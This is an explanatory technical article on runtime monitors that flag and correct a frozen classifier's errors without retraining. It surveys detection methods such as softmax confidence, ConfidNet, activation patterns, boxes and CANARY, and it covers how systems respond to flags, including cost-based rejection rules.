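# Runtime monitors that detect and correct a deployed classifier's errors without retraining

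## What is a runtime error monitor, and why not simply retrain the classifier?

A runtime error monitor is a small program that runs beside a trained classifier and estimates whether each of its predictions is wrong. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. It might sort photographs of road signs by type, or chatbot replies into safe and unsafe. Engineers add monitors to classifiers already in use that keep making mistakes and would be slow, expensive or impossible to retrain. The classifier's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so it is called a *frozen classifier*. When the monitor estimates that a prediction is probably wrong, it raises a *flag*. Some monitors only raise flags, while those that can also change or reject the output are called *correctors*.

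### What a classifier outputs, and why a good one still errs

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through a stack of layers. Each hidden layer produces a list of numbers, called a *feature vector*, and the final layer converts the last of these lists into one score per category. The category with the highest score becomes the label. The scores look like probabilities when rescaled to sum to one, but a network can give a wrong label a very high score. Feature vectors vary in length. The monitored layer has 40 numbers in the handwritten-digit network from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018). *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses language models as safety classifiers for chatbot traffic, and the relevant layer in those models has 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.

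The digit network labelled 98.81% of its validation images correctly and got one in every 84 wrong. More training data would not necessarily remove such errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), points out that two categories can overlap in the available measurements, so that identical inputs have different right answers, and that the chosen type of model may be too simple for the true boundary between categories. Other errors come from inputs unlike anything in the training set, such as readings from a broken sensor, or from *drift*, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the right labels.

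The safety classifiers in Sandoval and Topcu's experiments reproduce whatever policy was implicit in their training data, but a company deploying one may have its own written policy. A verdict that conflicts with the company's policy then counts as an error, even if it matches the training data.

### Reasons for leaving the classifier frozen

Developers may lack the computing power, the time or the original training set needed to retrain a classifier on its errors, as Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) note in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, also requires access to the weights, which a customer renting a classifier from a vendor may not have. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) add in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* that the developer has to train on the full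 original data to preserve what the system already does well, and that even then new errors may appear and the probability of damage cannot be known in advance.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured damage of this kind in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. A "negative flip" is an input that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. They trained an image classifier on some of the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, then trained a new version on an enlarged set of categories. Error on the old categories rose only from 25.55% to 28.40%, but 9.15% of the old-category test images were negative flips. By subtraction, about 6.3% had gone from wrong to right. The best training method they proposed cut the negative flips to 6.02%. The researchers expect most flips when categories are added, so retraining on an unchanged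 list should do less harm. Still, average accuracy is a poor guide to how many individual answers an update will break.

Regulation can add to the burden of retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has eased this burden for medical devices. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes when it first applies, then make them without a new marketing submission for each. Changes outside such a plan are harder to make, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still trigger a new submission. A corrector also changes the device's output, so a manufacturer can't safely assume that adding one avoids review.

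The other reasons also favour some monitors more than others. Cheng and colleagues build their monitor by running the training data through the network a second time, so losing that data rules out their monitor as well as retraining. A deployer who can read a network's hidden layers usually has its weights too, so lacking the weights is mainly a reason to use monitors that read only the outputs. Reversibility is probably the most general advantage. As Gorban and colleagues observe, the original system remains intact inside the corrected one, and an operator can always remove the corrector and go back to it.

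### The monitor as a map, and its place in the chain

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, supply a convenient formal definition. Let $F$ be the frozen classifier, which assigns to each input $u$ a label from a finite list $\mathcal{L}$, and let $\Phi(u)$ be a feature vector of $d$ numbers. A corrector is a map

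$$A:\ \mathcal{L}\times\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathcal{L}\cup\{\varnothing\},$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for "no label". The corrector receives $F(u)$ and $\Phi(u)$ and never the true label, which nobody has at that moment. If its output equals $F(u)$, the prediction stands. If the output is $\varnothing$, the system issues no label; this is *withholding*, which other writers call rejection or abstention. If the output is some other member of $\mathcal{L}$, the result is *label replacement*, or a *flip* when there are only two classes. Tyukin and colleagues' own corrector either keeps the label or withholds it. A monitor that only raises alarms always keeps the label and sends its warning separately.

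A monitor can also filter inputs before they reach the classifier. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, placed checks before and after a network that locates the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. Before the network runs, one check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the range of approaches the system is meant to handle. Another computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. After the network runs, a third check compares values from the layer just before the output with those recorded for correct detections in training.

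Filters in front of the classifier work with any classifier, but they have no information about how it processed the input. To catch errors on ordinary-looking inputs, a monitor needs information from the classifier itself. Reading the output scores requires the least access from the vendor. Reading hidden layers provides more information, and Sandoval and Topcu assume that kind of access, which a company has when it hosts the classifier on its own machines. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a design in which a single model learns both to predict and to reject, but it requires training the predictor, so it doesn't work for a frozen one.

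How a system uses a monitor's output depends on the application. For automated driving, *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) places monitors alongside redundant components. A later step merges the components' results and can adjust the decision based on the monitors' output.

### Counting hits and misses

The monitor on the digit network gives a worked example. For every training image that the network classified correctly, Cheng and colleagues recorded which of the 40 neurons in one layer were active and which were not. In use, the monitor compares the new image's on-off pattern with those stored for the predicted digit, and flags the prediction if the pattern differs from all of them in more than a set number of neurons. With a tolerance of one neuron, and scaled to 10,000 images, their published rates give these counts:

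| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier wrong | 44 | 75 | 119 |
| Classifier right | 157 | 9,724 | 9,881 |
| Total | 201 | 9,799 | 10,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor flags, here 44 of 119, or 37%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct predictions that it flags, here 157 of 9,881, or 1.6%. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, here 44 of 201, or 22%. Most of a monitor's flags can be mistaken even when its false-alarm rate is very low, because correct predictions far outnumber wrong ones. If the classifier were wrong 10% of the time, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a flag precision of about 72%.

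*Coverage* is the share of inputs for which the system still issues a label. If the operator withholds all 201 flagged predictions, coverage falls to 98%. *Residual error* is the error that remains in the issued labels. Here that is 75 mistakes, or 0.77% of issued labels and 0.75% of all inputs, down from 1.19% of all inputs before. The operator withholds 157 correct answers along with the 44 wrong ones. If the operator instead replaced the label on every flagged image, each of those 157 would become a *harmful override*, a correct prediction turned into a wrong one, and total errors would rise from 119 to at least 232.

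With a higher tolerance, the monitor's flags are more precise, but it catches fewer errors. At a tolerance of zero, it flags 7.66% of images and catches about 69% of the errors, with a flag precision of 11%. At two neurons, it flags 0.6% of images and catches about 16% of the errors, with a flag precision of 32%. These rates come from validation images and, as Cheng and colleagues state, carry over to operation only if the inputs there resemble those images.

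### Wrong, unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Much of the literature on monitors is about detecting *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are unlike those the classifier was trained on, on the theory that the classifier will fail on them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is only a proxy for detecting errors. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, so a misclassified input is out of scope even if it resembles the training data.

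Out-of-distribution inputs and misclassified inputs overlap only partly. If the input belongs to a category missing from the classifier's list, such as a frog shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog", the label must be wrong. But a classifier can still label many brightened photographs correctly. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94% on the original images to 80%, 55% and 38% as the brightness increased. It isn't obvious at which of these steps the images became out-of-distribution, and a monitor that rejected everything at the 80% step would discard four correct labels for each error it stopped. A classifier can also misread an input that closely resembles its training data, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss that error.

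Inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel them are usually called adversarial examples. The change to an image is often too slight for a person to notice. The term describes how an input was made, so it also covers inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Researchers disagree about how to categorize successful attacks. Guérin and colleagues list them among the things that others have counted as out-of-distribution, while Dario and colleagues treat them as a source of errors within the distribution. The dispute matters little for judging an error monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses a simpler standard, under which a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever the origin of the input.

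### Correcting outputs versus changing the classifier

Weight editing and test-time adaptation are also meant to fix errors without full retraining. Weight editing changes selected weights to alter particular outputs. Test-time adaptation adjusts some of the network's parameters during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Both change $F$ itself, so they may also change the labels of inputs that no one intended to affect. A corrector leaves $F$ unchanged and acts on individual outputs.

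The monitor can be updated, though. Sandoval and Topcu retrain theirs on freshly labelled cases when drift sets in, and in 79 of 100 simulated episodes this restored the earlier standard within a limited labelling budget. They reserve fine-tuning of the classifier for the remaining episodes. Fine-tuning is still useful as a fallback because a monitor of this kind uses only information already in the feature vector, so it cannot recover a distinction that the network has discarded.

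### A short history

The idea of letting a classifier give no answer is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful inputs and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Cheng, Gulati and Yan trace runtime monitoring to a separate tradition of fault detection, isolation and recovery, which engineers developed for safety-critical systems such as avionics.

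Correctors for deployed systems emerged in 2016, when Gorban, Burton and colleagues wrote about "legacy AI" and added a few simple linear units to a trained pedestrian-detection network. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) wrote that an ideal corrector should be simple, leave existing skills intact, learn quickly without repeated passes over the data, and accept new fixes without destroying earlier ones. Also in 2018, Cheng and colleagues introduced a neuron-activation monitor that used a record of correct predictions instead of a collection of known errors, and only raised warnings. Sandoval and Topcu's 2026 system also monitors a hidden layer, but it reverses the classifier's verdict whenever the estimated probability that the verdict is correct falls below one half.

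## How can a monitor tell that a particular prediction is probably wrong?

A monitor doesn't have the true label, so it computes a number that tends to differ between right and wrong predictions. The simplest monitors compute this number from the classifier's output scores. Others estimate it with a small extra network, or compare the values in a hidden layer with values from past correct predictions. An engineer then picks a threshold beyond which the monitor flags the prediction, usually by trying several on labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.

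### The top score

The raw category scores from a classifier's final layer are known as *logits*. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The usual measure of a classifier's confidence is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest probability that softmax assigns to any class. The monitor flags a prediction if this probability is too low. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them can make the classifier look very confident. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.84, and raising the first logit from 3 to 5 gives 0.98.

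Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this score on image, text and speech tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their classifier mislabelled about 5% of the test images. They measured how well the score separated errors from correct predictions using the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one has 100%. The softmax score reached 93% on CIFAR-10, 97% on handwritten digits, 87% on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, and 82% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

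The AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can be high even when flag precision is low. On CIFAR-10, flag precision averaged over all detection rates was 43%, compared with 5% for random flagging.

The softmax score misleads an operator who reads it as the probability that a prediction is right. The wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80%. Since no probability exceeds 100%, at least about 60% of those errors scored 50% or more, and a monitor that flagged only scores below 50% would have missed them. The digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score is still useful because correct predictions tend to score even higher, but operators have to use data to set the threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends either using 64-bit arithmetic or rescaling the logits first,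 because otherwise many very confident predictions can round to the same value, and the monitor can no longer rank them.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a geometric reason why the softmax score misses some errors. The final layer computes the logits from the feature vector $\phi$ as $z=W\phi+b$, and the softmax score reduces them to a single number. At any given $\phi$, the score changes fastest in one direction, and a small step at right angles to that direction leaves it almost unchanged. One of the image classifiers studied has feature vectors of 768 numbers, so the score is locally insensitive to 767 of 768 directions. Experiments are needed to show whether those directions contain information about errors.

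### The other logits

The top score also doesn't capture the pattern in the remaining logits. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) uses that pattern to detect errors caused by hardware faults. Radiation can flip a bit in the memory that holds a classifier's weights, which is a particular concern on spacecraft. The changed weight may then cause the classifier to mislabel an input it would otherwise get right.

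In one example, a digit classifier with one randomly flipped bit labelled an image of a 5 as a 7. When this classifier processes real sevens, the logit for 6 is normally the lowest of the ten. In the faulty case, that logit was among the highest, and the logits as a whole looked like those of a 5.

ESupNNet is a small neural network that takes all of a classifier's logits, rescaled to a common range, and estimates the probability that the prediction is wrong. It flags the prediction if that probability is above one half. For classifiers with 1,000 categories, it has two hidden layers of 250 and 100 neurons. Across five classifiers, it increased the number of parameters by between 0.3% and 1.1%. To train it, the researchers flipped random bits in each classifier's parameters and recorded the logits and whether the label was still right. Half of the resulting examples were errors, a quarter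 were correct predictions from the intact classifier, and a quarter were correct predictions from faulty versions.

On two ImageNet classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the monitor's detection rates ranged from 91% to 95%, its false-alarm rates from 2.6% to 12%, and its AUROC from 96% to 99%. These are impressive results for such a small network. However, half of the test cases were errors, which would be very unusual in deployment. With that share of errors, flag precision on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 was 96%. If faults corrupted one prediction in a hundred, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a flag precision of about 20%.

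The test also covers only one kind of error. Cano-Páez and colleagues used only images that the intact classifier labels correctly, so their results don't show whether ESupNNet can detect an intact classifier's ordinary mistakes. They didn't compare ESupNNet with the maximum softmax probability, so it isn't clear how much using the other logits improves detection.

### A learned estimate of confidence

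ESupNNet is trained on whether each prediction was right or wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues instead train their monitor to predict the *true class probability*. This is the softmax probability that the classifier gave to the correct category, whether or not it chose that category.

Suppose a two-way classifier outputs probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The maximum softmax probability is 0.65 whichever category is correct. The true class probability is 0.65 if the classifier is right and 0.35 if it is wrong. With $K$ categories, two rules always hold:

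- If the true class probability is above $1/2$, no other category can have a higher one, so the prediction is right.
- If it is below $1/K$, some other category must have a higher one, because the $K$ probabilities average $1/K$. The prediction is therefore wrong.

Between these values the prediction can be either right or wrong. For ten categories this range runs from 0.1 to 0.5, though Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong predictions there in practice.

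Computing the true class probability requires the true label, so a monitor can only estimate it. The researchers built a network called ConfidNet for this purpose. It consists of five layers attached to the classifier's last hidden layer, and its output $\hat c(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared difference between that output and the true class probability over $N$ labelled examples:

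$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat c(x_i)-p_{y_i^*}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i^*$ is the correct category of example $x_i$. The classifier's weights stay fixed. In a second stage, the researchers fine-tune a copy of its earlier layers for the monitor. This leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but requires running both sets of layers. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a longer treatment of the method, reports no benefit from making ConfidNet deeper.

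Compared with the softmax score, ConfidNet raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 91.5% to 92.1%, and average precision in flagging errors from 45% to 50%. On CIFAR-100, average precision rose from 72.0% to 73.7%. The largest gain in average precision was on a small digit classifier, from 38% to 57%.

Learning from a classifier's errors is hard mainly because a well-trained classifier makes few of them on its training data. It helps to train the monitor to predict the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, because this varies even among correct predictions. Training ConfidNet to predict only whether the classifier was right or wrong lowered average precision on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 48%.

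Training ConfidNet instead on the 10% of the data held back from the classifier cut average precision from 57% to 33% on the small digit classifier. That classifier was more than 97% accurate on the held-back digits, so 6,000 of them would contain fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was only 66% accurate on held-back images, 5,000 would contain about 1,700 errors, and average precision improved very slightly. Holding back more data would supply more errors but leave less for training the classifier. For a classifier already in service, the number of errors likewise depends on its accuracy and on how much fresh labelled data the operator can collect.

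A monitor can also be trained on deliberately induced errors. *FailSAE* (2026) adds noise, blur, spatter and colour saturation to training images and uses the classifier's resulting mistakes as examples for a failure predictor. This method produces plenty of errors, but a monitor trained on blurred images may learn to detect blur, which doesn't help with a sharp photograph of an ambiguous object.

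### Stored patterns and boxes

A monitor that learns only from correct predictions doesn't need examples of errors, which are scarce. One such monitor is the activation-pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues, which supplied the digit example in the previous section. It stores each on-off pattern as a string, with 0 for a neuron whose output is zero and 1 for a positive output. Its tolerance is the maximum *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two strings differ, allowed between a new string and a stored one. If the stored string is 001, a tolerance of one also admits 101, 011 and 000.

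The monitor stores the strings for each category in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. Looking up a new string takes at most one step per neuron, however many strings the diagram contains. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues keep only the neurons that most strongly influence the category's logit, as measured by the logit's derivative with respect to each neuron.

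The 2018 result by Cheng and colleagues on German traffic signs is the best known. With a tolerance of three, the monitor raised alarms on 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of those alarms flagged real errors, compared with an overall classifier error rate of 3.27%. The monitor covered only the stop-sign category and checked a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The sample also appears to have been tiny, since the published percentages for all four tolerance settings fit a set of 240 images, which would mean 11 alarms and 6 real errors. By the same calculation, the monitor would have caught 8 errors with a tolerance of zero, so it would have missed at least 2 with a tolerance of three. Cheng and colleagues report no detection rate.

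An on-off pattern discards how strongly each neuron responded. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps some of that information. Its method runs the training data through the classifier and collects the feature vectors of the correct predictions in each category. It then groups similar vectors into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron within each cluster. These ranges define a box with one dimension per neuron. In use, the monitor flags a prediction if its feature vector lies outside every box for the predicted category.

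*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives a small example in which the monitored layer has two neurons. Four training inputs that the classifier correctly assigned to class 1 have the feature vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71).

A single box around all four covers 0.078 to 0.79 on the first neuron and 0.062 to 0.71 on the second. Clustering splits them into two pairs with much smaller boxes. One covers 0.078 to 0.222 and 0.062 to 0.162, and the other covers 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.71. The choice affects which class 1 predictions the monitor flags:

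| Feature vector | Where it comes from | Single large box | Two small boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | New input | Accept | Accept |
| (0.58, 0.56) | New input | Accept | Flag |
| (0.289, 0.281) | Training input wrongly labelled class 1 | Accept | Flag |

The large box contains a known error because it includes a wide empty region between the two pairs. Smaller boxes reduce this problem, but if they fit the training data too tightly, the monitor flags almost every new input. Engineers can adjust the balance by changing the number of clusters or enlarging the boxes by a fixed percentage.

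Wu and colleagues add a second set of boxes around the feature vectors of known errors. Their monitor accepts a prediction if its feature vector lies only in a box of correct predictions, and returns "uncertain" if the vector also lies in a box of errors. It rejects everything else. In the example, the box of errors lies entirely inside the single large box, so the monitor would return "uncertain" for any input in the box of errors. The box of errors doesn't touch either of the small boxes.

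Each box stores only two numbers per neuron, so boxes need little memory and computation. Henzinger and colleagues used them to check 10,000 digit images in about 2 seconds while monitoring four layers. The activation-pattern monitor took 17 seconds with one layer and ran out of memory on an 84-neuron layer. Boxes also work with any type of neuron, whereas on-off patterns require neurons that can output exactly zero.

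However, we can learn little about ordinary errors from either set of box experiments. Henzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the categories in a dataset and tested whether the monitor rejected images from the others. They describe finding errors on familiar categories as a separate task. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothing. Their digit classifier was 99.24% accurate, so it mislabeled only about 76 digits, but it could not label any of the clothing correctly. They report few false alarms but many misses, though smaller clusters reduced the number of misses.

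### Changes between layers

Some monitors compare several layers of the classifier with each other instead of checking each against stored values. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes Dissector, which tests whether different layers lead to consistent decisions. Another monitor, SelfChecker, chooses the label by a vote across the layers.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats a classifier's activations as signals, like a sound recording. The monitor reads the activations at five points in a ResNet-50 classifier. At each point it computes 64 numbers describing their frequencies, 32 describing their variation at several scales (using wavelet decomposition), and 16 summarising their statistical distribution. A small recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, processes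 the five sets in order and outputs a probability of error. Its training begins with natural errors and gradually adds rotated, noisy and adversarial images.

The hypothesis is that frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier makes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones. That difference is statistically significant but only about a sixth of the spread within each group, so this measure alone could not separate wrong predictions from correct ones.

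The complete monitor achieved an average AUROC of 79.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5% for the maximum softmax probability and 55.7% for the best of seven baselines. However, the three training runs behind that average differed only in their random starting point, and they scored 50.0% (no better than chance), 90.9% and 96.2%. The softmax baseline is also suspiciously weak, since the same method reached 93% for Hendrycks and Gimpel and 91.5% for Corbière and colleagues on the same dataset. They used different classifiers, but a result so close to chance suggests a problem with the comparison. Only the monitor's best run would have beaten a baseline of 93%.

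In Arunan J's test run, removing one of the frequency analyses raised the monitor's score from 90.9% to 95.8%, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. On a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, the monitor scored 51.9%. The natural errors used for training and testing both came from the CIFAR-10 validation set, so the two sets may overlap. The experiment shows that hidden layers can contain a strong error signal, but not that frequency analysis is a dependable way to extract it.

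*TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for systems that locate objects in laser scans. The monitor summarises the system's activations over several successive frames and estimates whether the system has missed an object or will miss one in a later frame.

### What each level of access permits

With *black-box* access, an operator can submit inputs and read outputs but can't inspect the classifier's internal values. *White-box* access includes the hidden layers and usually the weights. The type of access determines which of these signals a monitor can use, although building a monitor may require more access than running it.

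| Signal | Needed in use | Needed to build the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Top score | Labelled examples to set a threshold |
| ESupNNet | All logits | Labelled inputs and the ability to alter the weights |
| ConfidNet | Last hidden layer, or the input if using the fine-tuned copy | Labelled examples, all output scores, and the earlier layers if copying them |
| Activation patterns and boxes | Chosen hidden layers | Labelled examples, usually the training data |
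| Spectral monitor | Five hidden layers | Labelled examples, including errors |

Cano-Páez and colleagues describe ESupNNet as suitable for a black-box classifier. That is true once it is running, but building it requires injecting faults into the classifier's weights, so in practice the vendor or a customer with a copy of the classifier would have to do it. If a vendor provides softmax probabilities for every category but no logits, the probabilities are nearly as useful, because their logarithms equal the logits minus a constant. If the vendor returns only the top score, only the softmax monitor can be used, and if it returns only a label, none of the monitors can.

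White-box access also allows more targeted designs, such as a separate simple classifier on the feature vector for each class the main classifier can predict. This access doesn't guarantee better detection, because the final layer already uses the feature vector to compute the maximum softmax probability. A new signal helps only if it adds information that this probability doesn't capture.

### Why errors on familiar inputs are harder to find

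Many hidden-layer monitors measure how unusual an input is, but unusual inputs and misclassified inputs only partly overlap. A 4 with a closed top, for example, is common in handwriting. If the classifier mistakes it for a 9, its feature vector may lie in the middle of the box for 9, and the monitor would not flag it.

Shin and Kim found that this mismatch can be severe. When they ranked one image classifier's predictions by distance to the nearest training examples, the AUROC for detecting errors was 49%, slightly worse than chance. Maximum softmax probability reached 85% on the same images. Results varied between classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) both tested a range of alternatives to softmax and found none that consistently beat it.

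Shin and Kim attribute this to redundancy. Training a classifier moves the feature vectors of different categories far apart, and ordinary distances mostly reflect this separation, which the softmax score already captures. Their monitor, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the feature vectors of correct training predictions vary most. It then measures, in the remaining directions, the distance from the new input to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified examples of the predicted category.

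CANARY then converts both this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, using correct predictions from a validation set. If $s_r$ is the share of those predictions with a larger distance than the new input, and $s_m$ is the corresponding percentile for the softmax score, the combined confidence is

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r.$$

The researchers chose the weight $w$ using validation data. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across their main classifiers, so the softmax score always received most of the weight.

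Shin and Kim tested the combination on corrupted and unusual versions of ImageNet photographs, using five classifiers and 77 sets of images for each. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of softmax alone in 379 of the 385 cases, and was at most 0.02 percentage points lower in the rest. The gains were also small. The average AUROC rose from 83.2% to 84.1% on the classifier with the weakest softmax score, and from 85.4% to 85.5% on one of the strongest. CANARY can't detect an error when the feature vector is typical of the wrong category in every direction. Shin and Kim suggest that finding such errors will require other evidence, such as the input's distance from the boundary between categories or measurements of the raw image.

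## What can a flag trigger, and when is each response justified?

A flag has no effect unless another part of the system responds to it. Responses range from a log entry to an emergency stop, and stronger ones do more harm when the flag is mistaken. Most research on monitors doesn't investigate what should follow a flag, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The right response depends on how likely the prediction is to be wrong and how bad each possible mistake would be.

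### From a log entry to an emergency stop

| Response | What the system outputs | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | The original label | None at the time, but true labels later |
| Raise an alarm | The original label with a warning | Who will act on the warning, and how soon |
| Withhold | No label | Cost of a missing label compared with a wrong one |
| Pass the case on | A label from a person or second model | Cost of the review, and the reviewer's error rate |
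| Clean the input and re-run | A new label from the same classifier | What is wrong with the input |
| Replace the label | A different label | Probability that the new label is right |
| Enter a safe state | A stop, or a simpler mode of operation | Which state is safe now, and the time needed to reach it |

When a flag only triggers logging, a false alarm wastes only storage and labelling time. Companies often store images from a running system and label them afterwards. Even if the classifier stays frozen, those labels can help to train or test the monitor. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends recording the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason for it each time a monitor escalates a case, so that auditors can check the decision later.

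An alarm helps only if someone can act on it in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers specify a required response, a deadline and a responsible authority for every condition they monitor. It also lists alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail. When most flags are false, as with the digit monitor, an operator soon has good reason to ignore them.

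Withholding a label requires a system that can work without it. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of transport on this point. A car's traffic-sign reader can skip an uncertain image, as long as it recognises the sign early enough for the car to brake or steer. Railway control systems already treat a component as broken if it produces no output for many cycles, and shut it down safely. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its other systems have to tolerate the missing output.

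A withheld case can go to a human expert or another model. Khokhar and colleagues adapt recovery blocks, an older software technique, so that backup classifiers run one after another until one gives a confident answer. The backups help only if they make different mistakes from the first classifier, so the researchers suggest measuring how often all of them misclassify the same input. Human review can take a lot of work when a monitor rejects many labels. On test images of broken pottery, the corrector built by Tyukin and colleagues rejected 730 of the classifier's 887 labels.

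Cleaning the input works when the monitor can identify the cause of the error. Software can reduce fog or noise in an image and fill in damaged pixels, and a backup sensor can replace a broken one. None of this helps if the correct category is missing from the classifier's list. It also doesn't help a pedestrian detector trained in summer to recognise people in winter coats, because the problem is that they look different from the people in the training images, not that the image is damaged.

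To replace a label, the system needs evidence for a particular alternative. A compromise is to issue a broader label. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* suggests answering "vehicle" when the classifier can't separate "car" from "truck".

The last resort is to switch the whole system to a safe state, ideally under a simple controller that doesn't depend on the classifier. Such controllers are hard to build when only a neural network can interpret the camera images, so designers often fall back on a human driver or emergency braking. Drivers may not react quickly enough, and braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot carrying a mug can put it down only if a suitable surface is within reach. A faulty sensor could also mislead both the monitor and the fallback.

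A fallback can become unreachable while the system is still choosing a response. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AESOP, a 2024 system by Sinha and colleagues in which a fast detector flags anomalies and a slower model chooses a fallback. Until the slower model has chosen, the controller avoids movements that would put the fallbacks out of reach. AESOP reached its recovery region in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that ignored the delay.

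One flag is rarely enough evidence to stop a whole system. *Assured autonomy* proposes a gradual escalation in which breaching a hard limit narrows the system's available actions, persistent breaches trigger a more conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires human authorisation. Repeated flags from successive images of the same scene are weaker evidence than they seem, since one harmless oddity could trigger them all.

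### When to withhold

Suppose a label has probability $e$ of being wrong. Let $c_w$ be the cost of issuing a wrong label and $c_a$ the cost of withholding, and let a correct label cost nothing. Issuing the label then has an expected cost of $e\,c_w$, while withholding always costs $c_a$. The system should withhold when

$$e>\frac{c_a}{c_w}.$$

Under Chow's rule, the system should withhold a label when the probability that it is wrong exceeds $t=c_a/c_w$, where $c_a$ is the cost of withholding a label and $c_w$ is the cost of a wrong one. If withholding costs \$5 and a wrong label costs \$50, the system should withhold whenever the probability of error exceeds 10%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) applies an equivalent form of the rule to measurements in quantum physics, which is to report the most probable answer if its probability is at least $1-t$ and otherwise reject.

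When a person reviews the withheld cases, $c_a$ should include the reviewer's mistakes. If a review costs $r$ and the reviewer is wrong with probability $e_2$, then $c_a=r+e_2c_w$, and the system should pass on a case when

$$e>\frac{r}{c_w}+e_2.$$

If a review costs \$5 and an error costs \$50, review is justified when the classifier's chance of being wrong exceeds 10%, assuming the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong 8% of the time, the threshold rises to 18%. The reviewer's error rate should be measured on flagged cases, which are probably harder than average.

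It is difficult to weigh a missed diagnosis against an hour of a specialist's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study two targets that avoid this comparison. An operator can cap the error rate among issued labels and maximise coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate. They prove that the best policy in both cases is still to withhold a label when its expected loss exceeds some threshold, even if the classifier is far from optimal. For these targets, the monitor only has to rank predictions correctly by risk, because the operator can find the threshold from data.

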